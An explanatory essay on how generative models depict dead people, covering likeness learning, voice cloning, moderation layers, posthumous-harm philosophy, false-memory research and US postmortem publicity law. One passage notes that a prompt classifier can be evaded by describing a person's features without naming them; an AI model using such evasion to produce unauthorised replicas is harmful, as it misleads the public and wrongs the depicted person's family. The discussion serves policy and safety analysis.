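# How Generative Models Should Handle Requests to Depict Deceased People

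## What is being asked for when someone asks a model to depict a dead person?

Generative models are computer programs that produce new pictures, video, speech or text in response to a request, usually a typed prompt. People often use them to depict someone who has died, such as a president whom a class is studying or a father whose children want to hear him again. CBS News, in *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (2026), reported on start-ups that build simulations of dead relatives from their emails, photographs and voice recordings. Any company that runs a generative model has to decide which requests to fulfil without being able to ask the person depicted.

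Six test requests show how far apart the cases lie:

1. A teacher wants Abraham Lincoln delivering the Gettysburg Address.
2. A cartoonist wants Margaret Thatcher, the former British prime minister, as a vampire.
3. A user wants a realistic, racially demeaning clip of the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr.
4. A shop wants a singer who died last month to endorse its product.
5. A widow wants her husband's voice to read a story to their child.
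6. A user wants an unlabelled, realistic clip of Princess Diana making a confession she never made.

Each request is for a depiction, meaning an image, video, voice recording or text persona (a chatbot that answers in the first person as if it were somebody) that presents an identifiable person. People recognise the subject by their likeness, which is chiefly the face, body and voice. The cartoon of Thatcher as a vampire uses her likeness but would not be mistaken for footage. A digital replica is a highly realistic computer-made depiction of an identifiable person in a performance or appearance that person did not give. The King and Diana clips would be digital replicas, and so would a convincing recording of the widow's husband. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) has a very similar definition, covering recordings and images made "to realistically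 but falsely depict an individual", and adds that a replica may be authorised or unauthorised.

### How a name becomes a face

Most image and video models are built the way Dieleman, a Google DeepMind researcher, described in a 2026 talk at the AI Engineer conference. Engineers first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a set of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. Next they train a generator to produce new sets of numbers of the same kind. The generator usually uses diffusion, starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. The decoding half of the autoencoder then turns the resulting numbers into a picture.

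The prompt guides how the model removes noise. The training pictures have captions, and when many pictures of the same face are captioned "Margaret Thatcher", training links the name to that face. The model can then depict her in a pose or place in which she was never photographed.

An image model needs a fair number of photographs of a person to produce a likeness. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, an image model whose training pictures are open to inspection. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, some photographed often and others rarely, generated 1,000 images of each, and used face-recognition software to compare the results with real photographs. People with few training pictures were rendered with almost no resemblance. Resemblance jumped once the number of pictures passed a threshold,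 which was 364 for celebrities and 234 for politicians in the two earlier versions, and 527 and 369 in the latest one. Verma and colleagues suspect that politicians needed fewer because they more often appear alone. One celebrity had 706 training pictures but appeared alone in only six, and her generated faces scored low for resemblance.

Those models are old, and Verma and colleagues do not claim that the numbers apply to other models, but the general pattern probably does. A name should be enough for a model to depict King, Thatcher or Diana, but almost certainly not the widow's husband. Whether it is enough for the shop's singer depends on how famous the singer was. Newer systems can also make up for gaps in their training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes an image model that can search the live web while it prepares a picture, so it may be able to depict someone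 whose face it never learned to connect to a name.

### Photographs, recordings and messages

If a model can't depict someone from their name alone, the user can supply reference material, such as photographs. *TriDF* (2025), a benchmark for detecting deepfakes, distinguishes several methods that use such material. Identity-preserving generation uses a few reference photographs to place the person in new scenes. Image-to-video generation animates a single still image according to a written prompt. Talking-head synthesis matches the person's lips, expression and head movements to an audio track.

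None of this requires much material or money. *AudioLift* (2026) presents a method that builds a speaking head from one picture and an audio track. Its test pictures include a portrait by the fifteenth-century painter Petrus Christus, whose sitter was never photographed. The system in *Avatar V* (2026) works from a short video and also reproduces small facial habits, such as a lopsided smile. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) reports that Chinese start-ups were charging mourners as little as 20 yuan, about three dollars, to turn an uploaded photograph into a moving, speaking avatar.

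Cloning a voice takes even less source material. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech model that clones a voice from three seconds of audio and can generate more than ten minutes of continuous speech. A voicemail greeting could be enough for the widow. Lincoln died before anyone could record speech and play it back, so the teacher can have his face and his words but only an invented voice.

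Media differ in how much they attribute to the dead person. A still image shows one moment, video adds conduct, and sound adds speech. Face and voice used to come from separate tools, because models that generate video and sound together gave users no control over whose voice they produced. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) shows that, with a small addition to such a model and some further training, users can choose the voice by supplying a short reference recording.

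A text persona has no face or voice, so it falls outside the definition of a digital replica. Developers build one by training or prompting a language model with a person's messages, posts and emails, as Eugenia Kuyda did in 2016 with the texts of a friend, Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. Spitale and Germani point out that such a persona will inevitably produce statements the real person never made, on any subject the user raises. A teacher can check every word of a recreated Gettysburg Address against the known text, but there is no such text for checking a conversation with a dead friend.

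### Where a request can be stopped

A company's specification is its written rules for how its model should respond to different kinds of request. The model over-refuses if it declines to make the Lincoln video when the specification allows it, and under-refuses if it produces the Diana clip when the specification forbids it. Both errors are departures from the specification, so a model could avoid them while following a foolish one.

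The company can intervene at five points, and the earliest is the training data. Developers can remove pictures or captions so that the model never links a name to a face. OpenAI filters its data to reduce personal information, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. But removing King from the data would block every history lesson that depicts him as well as the demeaning clip, and it would do little against a user who uploads a photograph.

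Next, the model itself can refuse. In a chat product, the user writes to a language model, which can also ask what the picture is for or suggest a changed version. OpenAI uses a language model to check requests against its policies, and rejects those it judges to break the rules before they reach the image generator.

A classifier is a second model that sorts prompts or outputs into allowed and disallowed. As a separate check, a prompt classifier examines the typed text and any uploaded picture before generation, so a user can mislead it by describing Diana's hair, dress and sapphire ring without naming her.

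An output classifier examines the finished product and may catch what the prompt's wording concealed. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company scanned video frames and audio transcripts for Sora 2, its video model. Neither classifier can observe how the clip is used later. Diana's false confession might be posted with an "AI-generated" label or without one, and the frames would be identical. Partly for this reason, OpenAI adds origin data and an invisible watermark to its pictures, though neither stops anyone from making or posting the clip.

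The remaining point of control is removal after publication. Viewers report a video, staff or software review it in context, and the platform takes it down. The U.S. Copyright Office has recommended a federal law that would give online services a legal incentive to remove unauthorised replicas once they have notice of them. Of the five points of control, only removal can take account of how a depiction was used, but it happens after people have watched it.

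Not every model has all of these safeguards. The Qwen Team released its speech models under a licence that lets anyone download and run them. When someone runs them at home, no company's classifiers check the prompt or the output. The only remaining limits are what training left in or out of the model, and removal if the result is posted on a platform that polices such content.

Where the full set of layers exists, reducing one kind of error can increase the other. OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters with thousands of prompts from testers who were trying to provoke violations, and published the share of forbidden content that the filters caught and the share of permitted content that they let through. For self-harm, the filters caught 99.7% of forbidden content, the highest share of six categories, but let through only 94.6% of permitted content, the lowest. For extremism and hate, the figures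 were 96.8% and 99.1%. This tradeoff doesn't always hold, since the filters did better on both measures for sexual content that used someone's likeness than for sexual content that did not. None of the six categories isolates depictions of the dead, so these figures don't show how often the filters would have blocked the teacher's request or let the Diana clip through.

### What death changes

When the person depicted is alive, a company can leave many of the decisions to them. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes how this worked in the Sora app, which the company shut down in April 2026 (*What to know about the Sora discontinuation*). Users who added their likeness to the app decided who else could use that likeness and could withdraw permission. They could also see every video that included them, even other people's drafts, and delete or report it.

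Each of those controls requires a living person to use it. A dead person cannot consent, object to a particular clip, or correct the record afterwards, so Diana cannot deny a false confession attributed to her. Sora's consent rule had this gap. Rosenberg recounts in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that the app permitted depictions of dead celebrities, and that OpenAI offered their estates an opt-out only after users had made demeaning videos of King.

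Some people do leave instructions, but Spitale and Germani note that most of the dead never agreed to be depicted by a model. Consent is also hard to infer from what they left behind. Spitale and Germani observe that someone might be content for their family to read their diary but not want a machine to use it to write new statements in their name.

Other people may then act on the dead person's behalf. An estate consists of the heirs, executors or company that hold a dead person's rights, or claim to, since such rights may not exist. A postmortem right, which others can enforce over a person's likeness or reputation after death, exists in some places and not in others. American privacy rights typically cover only the living, according to the U.S. Copyright Office, which also thinks that any protection against replicas after death should be limited in time. The European Union's data protection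 law does not cover the dead. A famous singer may have a company that handles requests to use the singer's face, but the widow would have to handle such requests for her husband herself.

The people left behind do not always want the same thing, and none of them can know for certain what the dead person would have wanted. Spitale and Germani describe the parents of the Chinese singer Qiao Renliang, who were outraged when fans made an avatar of their son without asking. They also describe the parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, who made an avatar of their son and let a journalist interview it in public as part of their campaign for gun control. In Arizona in 2025, the family of Christopher Pelkey, the victim of a road-rage killing, played the court a video in which an avatar of Pelkey spoke words of forgiveness to the man who had shot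 him. The sentencing judge said he loved it. Prada (2026) reports in *A Dead Man's AI Doppelgänger Spoke in Court* that appeal judges have since found the use of the video fundamentally unfair. The family may well have been right about what Pelkey would have said, but the court had no way to confirm it with him.

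## Who can be wronged by a depiction of someone who has died?

Dolly Parton, the American country singer, died of cancer in Nashville on 25 August 2026, aged 80. *Dolly Parton, music star, actor and beloved figure who spanned generations* (Hall and Dalton, 2026), an Associated Press obituary, described her as a rare celebrity who appealed to people of every age and political leaning. Within days, people were posting AI depictions of things she had never done. *Dolly Parton's Sister Asks People to Stop Posting AI Slop* (Novak, 2026) describes a video in which Parton arrives in heaven and finds Tupac Shakur, Michael Jackson and Marilyn Monroe, and a song she performs with artificial versions of Elvis Presley and Whitney Houston. Two days after her death, President Donald Trump posted an AI image of himself with her, although there seems to be no evidence that they ever met.

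*Dolly Parton and the Tribute Flood* (2026), a post on the blog SmarterArticles, recounts that YouTube was promoting videos with invented thumbnails of Parton in a hospital gown, with tubes taped to her face. The blog credits the discovery to Mashable, so this detail is second-hand and less secure than the rest. Parton's sister Stella then wrote on Instagram on 4 September that there was "a tremendous amount of AI and endless garbage" online and that it was hard to ignore, and she asked people to show more compassion. Her complaint is well documented, by Novak, by Patton (2026) in *Dolly Parton's Sister Says 'Fake AI Garbage' Has Been Challenging to Ignore*, and by Euronews (2026) in *Dolly Parton’s sister criticises 'AI and endless garbage'*.

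Parton had answered an earlier fake herself. SmarterArticles reports that in October 2025, after she postponed some concerts for medical treatment, an AI image spread of her in a hospital bed with the singer Reba McEntire praying beside her. Parton posted a video saying she wasn't dying and joked about the picture. Since August 2026, any answer has had to come from somebody else, and it is not obvious who would have a complaint. Parton herself might, as might her family, the public that wants to know what she really did, and the groups of people she stood for.

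### The dead person

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death should not trouble anyone. The Blog of the APA's *Two Ancient and Unpersuasive Arguments about Death* (2018) quotes his reason: "so long as we exist, death is not with us", and once death comes we no longer exist. His subject was death itself, but the reasoning extends to events after it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) treats as a separate topic. Applied to depictions, it runs as follows:

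1. Death ends a person's existence.
2. If a depiction harms someone, the harm must fall on them at a time when they exist.
3. So a depiction made after someone's death could harm them only while they were alive.
4. But at that time nobody had made the depiction, and causes do not work backwards.
5. Therefore a depiction made after someone's death cannot harm them.

Anyone who believes in an afterlife will reject the first premise, that the dead no longer exist, but much of the philosophical debate takes it for granted, as Geoffrey Scarre does in *Speaking of the Dead*. The second premise, that nothing can be bad for someone who doesn't exist, is easy to confuse with a weaker idea, that nothing is bad for people unless they experience it. Thomas Nagel's well-known reply to the weaker idea is that being betrayed by a friend is bad even if you never find out, because discovering a betrayal hurts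 only because the betrayal was already bad. His reply doesn't refute the second premise, since the betrayed person exists. Ernest Partridge, whom Scarre quotes, based the Epicurean objection on existence, arguing that after death there is no longer anyone to have interests.

George Pitcher's article *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) distinguishes two things people can mean by a dead person, as Hauskeller (2017) explains. The "post-mortem person" is whatever remains now, which is dust and can't be harmed. The "ante-mortem person" is the one who lived. On this view, a lie about Parton harms the woman who existed and was giving interviews in 2023.

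In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg defines harming someone as wrongfully setting back one of their interests, where a person has an interest in something if they have a stake in how it turns out. Parton's interest in a comfortable old age ended with her, but her interest in the success of the Imagination Library, her charity that sends free books to children, arguably did not, because the charity can still thrive or fail. Feinberg thinks a person's interest in a good name can survive in the same way.

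According to Feinberg, a person whose interest is defeated after their death was in a harmed condition from the time they acquired that interest. Pitcher denies that this involves backward causation, in which an image from 2026 would have had an effect on Parton in 2023. Writing while Ronald Reagan was president, he pointed out that if the world were to end during the next presidency, it would already be true that Reagan was the second-to-last president, and nobody would think that the catastrophe had caused this backward in time.

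The example answers the objection about backward causation, but it doesn't establish harm, since being the second-to-last president would not have made Reagan's life any worse. James Stacey Taylor argues similarly in *The Myth of Posthumous Harm* (2005) that people's lives are unaffected when someone thwarts their interests after they die. Pitcher's defenders can point back to the undiscovered betrayal, which also doesn't change anything the victim feels. Taylor's side can reply that the betrayal at least happened during the victim's life. The two sides disagree about whether a life can go worse because of something that made no difference to it while it lasted, and it is hard to see what further argument would persuade either of them.

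Rejecting Epicurus's view that death does not harm the person who dies also doesn't settle whether events after death can harm them. The two questions may well have different answers, though the book chapter *Posthumous harms* notes with surprise that many philosophers think they must have the same one. Death plausibly harms people by depriving them of years they would have enjoyed, which a fake video does not do.

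A rule about depictions might not need to rest on harm. Pitcher begins by claiming that people can wrong the dead, which Hauskeller regards as less controversial than claiming that the dead can be harmed. Someone who promises a dying friend to burn her letters and then publishes them has betrayed her, whether or not her life went any worse. Ignoring a dead person's clear refusal is similar, though probably less serious if nobody promised to respect it. Novak quotes Parton as saying something close to a refusal in 2023: "I hope nobody can ever replicate me or what I do."

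Kant also believed that slander wrongs dead people who lived well, and that anyone may defend them, relative or not. He admitted that he could not show how this was possible. Scarre finds two ideas in Kant's brief remarks. One is that the living owe justice to the dead themselves, which again raises the problem of how someone who no longer exists can be owed anything. The other is that praise and blame are worth getting right, which a convinced Epicurean could accept.

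Epicurus's argument does not affect a further duty, to living people who dislike the thought of what strangers may do with their names after they die. A general practice of restraint would reassure them. Scarre accepts that this argument has force but says it gives people a reason to be careful only for the sake of the living. That may be reason enough for a company writing a specification, because all its users are living people who will die.

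These views differ most on depictions that are false but flattering. Euronews' *‘Disgusting’: Donald Trump faces backlash for posting AI image* (2026) describes Trump's picture as showing him and Parton walking arm in arm at the White House, which is not degrading. If Epicurus is right, the picture did Parton no harm, and only the living can have a complaint. On Pitcher and Feinberg's view, the answer depends on what she cared about. According to ArtistDirect's *Stella Parton Calls Out AI-Generated Garbage After Dollys Death* (2026), her sister said that Parton chose not to express opinions on politics, so a picture that suggests a political friendship sets back an interest she had, even if it makes her look honoured. It would not set back the interests of a singer who had wanted a president's attention. If the duty is to respect a refusal, the flattery is irrelevant, because Parton hoped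 that nobody would replicate her. If the duty is to get praise and blame right, undeserved credit is a mistake, as undeserved blame is. A specification that forbade only degrading depictions would allow Trump's image, which is at least questionable on every view except the Epicurean one.

### The relatives

Relatives are alive, so their claims don't depend on whether the dead can be wronged. A relative who objects to a depiction may be describing grief, offence or injury, and these need to be distinguished. Grief is pain at the loss, which a realistic clip can revive. Offence is anger or disgust at the way strangers are treating someone the relative loved. Injury is a setback to the relative's own interests, such as money, safety, privacy or reputation. Feinberg, in his work on the limits of the criminal law, distinguished harm from offence in much the same way and thought offence was less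 serious.

Most of what Stella Parton described was grief and offence. She wrote of pressure and insensitivity from strangers, and of people who exploit the tragedies of others. The clearest injuries in the case were to people outside the family. Novak reports that Allure Security found scams using Parton's image on social media in the days after she died, and her charity work would make her face useful to anyone collecting money under false pretences. Among the six test requests, the Diana clip could easily injure her relatives. If the invented confession concerned her marriage or her sons, it would also be a false statement about living people.

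Grief and offence still have some moral weight. Generative models seem to have increased the number of depictions. SmarterArticles observes that a bereaved family can decline an interview but cannot control what appears in a social media feed. Zelda Williams and Bernice King, the daughters of the actor Robin Williams and of Martin Luther King, have asked people to stop sending AI videos of their fathers.

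Distress is a flawed test because it doesn't track whether anyone behaved badly. Commenters under one of the artificial Parton songs called it a "wonderful tribute", and they presumably meant it. A sincere portrait and a cynical one can look the same to the dead person's sister. An accurate biography can also hurt a family more than a silly video does, yet few people would want relatives to be able to stop it.

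A dictator's daughter may grieve as deeply as anyone, and she may be innocent of what her father did. But Kant held that a well-founded accusation against a dead person is still legitimate, and if he was right, her pain doesn't entitle her to suppress one. Much of what hurts her is true. The families of the dictator's victims, who are usually far more numerous, may also find a heroic portrait of him unbearable. Her distress seems best treated as a reason to refuse gratuitous cruelty, such as a clip made to taunt her, but not a film about his crimes.

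### The public that relies on the record

A false depiction may also mislead people who never knew the subject. Scarre discusses two examples from the theatre. Peter Shaffer's play *Amadeus* (1979) presented the composer Antonio Salieri, without any basis, as Mozart's murderer, and the villainy of Shakespeare's Richard III still affects the real king's reputation. The Richard III Society has campaigned since 1924 to clear him, although Scarre adds that most historians remain sceptical of its case on the gravest charges. Both examples suggest that invented scenes can have a lasting effect on how people see the dead. They don't show how often this happens or whether realism makes it worse, but experiments have examined those questions.

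The closest study to Trump's picture is *False Memories of Fabricated Political Events* (2013), in which Steven Frenda, Eric Knowles and colleagues asked 5,269 people about three real political events and an invented one, which came with a photograph. One of the photographs showed Barack Obama shaking hands with the president of Iran. About half of the participants said they remembered the invented event, and 27% said they had seen it on the news. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to remember Obama's handshake, so people seem to have accepted most readily what suited their politics. Because every invented event had a photograph, we can't tell from the study how much the photographs contributed.

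In *Changing History* (2007), Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Elizabeth Loftus showed 299 Italians original or doctored photographs of the 1989 protest in Tiananmen Square and a peaceful 2003 protest in Rome. People who saw a doctored picture of the Rome protest remembered it as more violent and more damaging than people who saw the original did.

The effect may be larger with current tools. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pat Pataranutaporn, Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) divided 200 people into four groups of 50. Everyone looked at a set of photographs and then did an unrelated task. One group then saw the same photographs again, while the other three saw AI-edited versions, AI videos made from the originals, or AI videos made from the edited versions. The group that saw videos made from edited photographs reported 2.05 times as many false memories as the group that saw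 the originals again, and was more confident in them.

In *Face/Off*, Gillian Murphy, Didier Ching and colleagues (2023) showed 436 people deepfake clips of film remakes that do not exist, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith in the lead. On average, 49% of participants falsely remembered the remakes, but short written descriptions misled people just as well as the videos did, which weakens the case for blaming the technology. If that holds more widely, a false caption about Parton could do as much damage as a false picture, and a company that blocked the picture would protect the record less than it hoped.

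None of the four experiments was designed to test depictions of dead people. Obama and Smith were both alive, the protest pictures showed crowds, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested memory for photographs that participants had only just seen. The dead are probably at least as easy to misremember, because they cannot issue a denial, but someone as thoroughly documented as King might be harder to misremember than a half-forgotten politician. The experiments give good grounds for worrying about the unlabelled Diana clip, but much weaker grounds for worrying about Thatcher as a vampire, because nobody will remember that as a real event.

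A clear and lasting label might meet most of the public's concern about a realistic clip, but it would do little for a relative like Stella Parton. SmarterArticles reports that most of the hospital thumbnails were already labeled as made with AI.

### Groups the person stood for

A racially demeaning clip of King also insults Black Americans. Its maker picked him because he stood for their equal standing, and the clip insults them even if King is beyond harm and his children never see it. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), Jeremy Waldron argues that members of a vulnerable group need assurance that others will treat them as equals in ordinary life, and that published contempt for the group weakens it. His argument concerns living people, so it applies to this clip without any theory of posthumous harm. A single clip probably doesn't weaken anyone's assurance, but thousands of them, recommended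 to strangers, plausibly could.

The argument doesn't extend to everyone who identifies with a famous person. Parton's fans disliked Trump's picture, but being her fan exposes nobody to discrimination, and they were really offended on her behalf. Thatcher's admirers may dislike the vampire cartoon for a similar reason. If political followers had a claim of this kind, every party could demand protection for its dead leaders. The claim is strongest when a depiction uses the dead person to attack people for what they are. It applies even when the dead person was unknown. A mocking video of an anonymous Holocaust victim would still attack living Jews, even if no relative were left to complain and the video hardly affected the historical record.

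### Which of these interests fade with time

Scarre argues that the claims of the dead do not weaken with age. Setting aside the pain to people who knew Diana, spreading a scandalous lie about Cleopatra is as wrong as spreading one about Diana. This follows from treating the person who lived as the victim, because Cleopatra was as real in her day as Diana was in hers. But the interest that a lie would harm may not last as long as the person's moral status. Scarre points out that most people care what those around them will think and seldom worry about the opinions of strangers centuries later, so a fake depiction of Cleopatra may not frustrate anything she wanted. There is also less evidence of what people who died long ago would have wanted. A journalist could ask Parton what she thought of being replicated, but nobody knows what Lincoln would have said about appearing in a video.

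The distress of relatives fades most predictably, since it ends when nobody who remembers the person is left. But a child who hears a dead father's voice at five may be hurt by its misuse at any time over the next eighty years.

The public's interest in accuracy doesn't fade, and it may grow for a while. Stella Parton can say today that her sister kept out of politics, but in a century people will have only the record, including any fakes in it. The reasons for allowing depictions also grow over that time, because a class that wants to watch Lincoln speak has no footage of him.

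A group's claim to have been wronged by a depiction depends more on how other people treat the group now than on when the person depicted died. A demeaning clip of Martin Luther King Jr., who died in 1968, insults millions of living people, while a cartoon of William the Conqueror as a Norman brute insults practically no one.

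## What rights over a likeness survive death in the United States?

Tennessee gives heirs unusually broad rights over a dead person's face and voice. The family of someone who lived and died in Wisconsin would probably have no such rights.

In the United States, the right of publicity can survive a person's death. It is a right to control certain uses of one's name and likeness, especially commercial ones. There is no general federal right of publicity, so each state's legislature or courts decide whether heirs can inherit it and for how long. Courts usually apply the law of the place where the person was domiciled, or had their permanent home, at death. American law gives the dead little other protection. In general, nobody can sue for defamation of someone who has died, so a false confession attributed to Princess Diana is not defamatory now, though she could have sued over it while she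 was alive.

### How the right came to survive death

Bela Lugosi played Count Dracula for Universal Pictures in 1931 and died in 1956. From 1960 Universal licensed other companies to put his Dracula on toys, posters and model kits, and in 1966 his widow and son sued. The trial judge awarded them $70,000. In *Lugosi v. Universal Pictures* (1979), the Supreme Court of California reversed the award by four votes to three. The majority held that the right to exploit Lugosi's likeness belonged to him alone and "must be exercised, if at all, by him during his lifetime". Chief Justice Rose Bird, dissenting, thought a famous likeness was closer to property, which people build up by their work and may want to leave to their children. She proposed that the right last fifty years after death, by analogy with copyright.

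A California statute in force since 1985, now section 3344.1 of the Civil Code, lets heirs control the commercial use of a dead celebrity's name, voice and likeness. This right originally lasted fifty years after the celebrity's death, and the legislature extended it to seventy in 1999.

Georgia's courts created the right without a statute. In *Martin Luther King, Jr., Center for Social Change v. American Heritage Products* (1982), a company was selling plastic busts of King without his family's permission. King had never traded on his likeness, so the Georgia Supreme Court had to decide whether there was anything to inherit. It held that there was, reasoning that someone who avoids commercial exploitation in life deserves at least as much protection from it after death as someone who welcomed it. The court put no limit on how long the right lasts. But it described the wrong as using a person's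 likeness for the user's own financial gain, a description that fits a racially demeaning clip of King much less well if whoever posts it makes no money.

### Why it matters where the person lived

Marilyn Monroe died at her house in Los Angeles in 1962. She also had an apartment in New York, and her executor treated New York as her permanent home, which spared the estate most of California's inheritance tax. Most of her property went to her acting teacher, Lee Strasberg, and later to a company his widow set up.

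In 2007 that company and its licensing agent were in a dispute with the family of Sam Shaw, who had photographed Monroe, over T-shirts sold in Indiana. The company and its agent relied on a 1994 Indiana statute. The federal judge in *Shaw Family Archives v. CMG Worldwide* held that Monroe could not have left anyone a right that did not exist when she died in 1962. At that time, neither New York nor California had a right of publicity that survived death.

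California's legislature responded within months. It extended the state's right to people who had died as far back as 1938 and provided that the right passes under their wills. The change could help Monroe's successors only if she had been a Californian, so they argued that she was. In *Milton H. Greene Archives v. Marilyn Monroe LLC* (2012), a federal appeals court refused to let them change their position, because her estate and its successors had told courts and tax officials for some forty years that she was a New Yorker. They lost because New York still had no postmortem right.

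Diana's estate lost for a similar reason. It sued the Franklin Mint in California for selling dolls and plates with her likeness. In *Cairns v. Franklin Mint* (2002), a federal appeals court applied the law of Great Britain, where she had lived, and found no postmortem right of publicity there. If courts read California's newer rules the same way, her estate could not use them against the unlabelled confession clip, even if a Californian made it with a Californian company's model.

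Indiana and Washington have tried to avoid this result by protecting the likenesses of dead people wherever they lived. A federal appeals court upheld Washington's law in *Experience Hendrix v. Hendrixlicensing.com* (2014), a case about Jimi Hendrix merchandise, although Hendrix had been domiciled in New York. But the court limited its ruling to the disputed sales within Washington. That limit is hard to apply to a video that people can watch in every state at once.

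### Five states compared

The table covers four states that have a postmortem right and Wisconsin, which has none. It leaves out the exceptions most of these laws make for news, satire, documentary and similar uses.

| State | Whom the law covers | What requires consent | How long after death | Main remedy in a civil suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | People whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at death or gained it by their death | Use on goods or in advertising; since 2025, also a digital replica in an expressive video or sound recording | 70 years | The greater of $750 or actual losses, plus profits; for a digital replica in an expressive work, the greater of $10,000 or actual losses |
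| New York | The same group, if domiciled in New York at death; for digital replicas, professional performers | Use on goods or in advertising; a performer's digital replica in an audiovisual work, sound recording or live musical performance | 40 years | The greater of $2,000 or actual losses, plus profits |
| Tennessee | Everyone, famous or not | Use in advertising or fundraising; knowingly making an unauthorised voice or likeness public; supplying a tool whose main purpose is to produce one | 10 years, then for as long as the heirs keep using the likeness commercially | A court order to stop, actual losses and profits |
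| Indiana | People whose name, voice, likeness or mannerisms have commercial value, wherever they lived | Commercial use within Indiana | 100 years | The greater of $1,000 or actual losses, plus profits; up to triple damages if deliberate |
| Wisconsin | Only the living | Nothing, once the person is dead | No protection | None |

The older provisions mostly cover merchandise and advertising. The shop that wants to use a recently dead singer to endorse its product would need consent in any of the first four states. Even in Wisconsin, it might face a federal trademark claim for false endorsement, which depends on customers being misled.

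California's 1985 statute exempted plays, books, films and other creative works, so a studio could put a computer-generated Lugosi in a new film without asking his family. AB 1836, enacted in 2024, narrowed that exemption. Unless an exception applies, anyone who produces, distributes or makes available a digital replica of a dead celebrity in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording now needs the heirs' consent, even if they aren't selling anything.

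New York has made a similar change. Its section 50-f, in force since 2021, at first restricted digital replicas of performers only when the public was likely to think they were authorised, and a conspicuous disclaimer was enough to avoid liability. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment, S.8391, on 11 December 2025. Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Kastelic explain in *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* that liability now depends on whether the user knew the replica was unauthorised, and that a news outlet or other media company that merely carries an unauthorised use is not liable without actual knowledge of the violation. The 2021 law covered only people who died after it took effect, which excluded Monroe.

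Tennessee's law goes furthest. In 2024 the state amended its existing statute with the ELVIS (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) Act, which added the voice, including imitations of it, and the provision on tools. The Act also covers anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that nobody authorised it, and on its face this doesn't require an advertisement or a sale. Someone who posted the artificial duet of Parton with Elvis Presley and Whitney Houston, knowing it was unauthorised, might therefore be liable to Parton's estate even if they meant it as a tribute. Unauthorised commercial use is also a minor crime in Tennessee.

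Fame matters much less in Tennessee than in the other states. The widow's husband would have a postmortem right there for at least ten years. In California, New York or Indiana, he would have one only if his voice had commercial value, which it almost certainly didn't.

Under all of these laws, the test is whether someone with authority agreed to the depiction, not whether it is degrading or respectful. An estate can therefore object to a flattering portrait or license a humiliating one. The right belongs to whoever inherited or bought it, and they may not be the people who are grieving. Stella Parton would have no claim as a sister unless she also held a share of the rights, and the Black Americans whom the King clip insults would have no claim.

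### The proposed federal right

Since 2023, members of Congress have been trying to add a national right through the NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe). Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes the May 2026 bill, S. 4591 in the Senate and H.R. 8915 in the House, as the fourth version in roughly three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on 18 June, as the lawyer Kirsten Donaldson (2026) reported.

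The bill then stalled on the Senate floor. On 30 September one of its main sponsors, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Ted Cruz of Texas objected, saying that satire and the AI images Trump shares might violate it. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, adds that Cruz had voted for the bill in committee. A second attempt reportedly failed on 17 November. Unless both houses pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

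Any later version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) will probably start from the committee's text. Much as the Copyright Office does, that text defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic electronic representation" of a readily identifiable person's voice or visual likeness. The definition includes real performances whose fundamental character has been materially altered, but would exclude authorised remixing and remastering of a recording.

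Every individual, "living or dead", would have a right to authorise digital replicas of themselves, whether or not they ever made money from their likeness. People could not sell the right outright while alive, but they could license it for up to ten years at a time. At death it would pass by will, or to the next of kin like other personal property.

The heirs would then have the right for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time if they showed active, authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the last two years of each term and filed a notice with the Copyright Office. The right would end no later than seventy years after the death. The committee added a rule that keeping an old film or recording on sale counts as active use if the person is readily identifiable in it. Heirs of a singer whose albums are still on sale could therefore renew without doing anything new.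 The widow would probably lose the right after ten years because her husband left no recordings that anyone sells.

The right would extend to people who died before the law passed. If someone had been dead for ten years or more, the right holder would have to register within ninety days of the law taking effect and show public use in the two years before its enactment. King's estate could keep the right until 2038 at the latest, and Diana's until 2067. The bill does not mention domicile, so Diana's estate might gain an American right that the courts denied it in 2002. Monroe's successors might gain one too, but only until 2032. Lincoln has been dead for more than seventy years, so the teacher would not need permission from anyone.

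To have a clip removed, the right holder would send the website a notice identifying the person and the clip and stating a good-faith belief that the use was unauthorised and fell under none of the exceptions. A site that mainly hosts user uploads would have to take the clip down as soon as was technologically and practically feasible. It would also have to remove exact copies that people uploaded later, which it would find by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a file that identify it. It would not have to search for other replicas.

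A user who thought the removal was a mistake could send a counter-notice, but would need to have it notarized and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The site could then restore the clip after at least fourteen days, unless the right holder had sued, but it would not have to. A cautious site might well leave a lawful clip down, since restoring it is risky and brings little benefit. The main protection against abuse is a penalty of at least $25,000 for a notice that knowingly misrepresents the facts. A right holder who sent a notice without considering the exceptions in good faith would be treated as having knowingly misrepresented the facts.

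A successful plaintiff would receive actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or a fixed sum if that was greater:

- An individual would owe $5,000 for each work that contained the replica.
- An online service that had made a good-faith effort to follow the removal rules would owe $25,000 for each work, as would a company that was not an online service.
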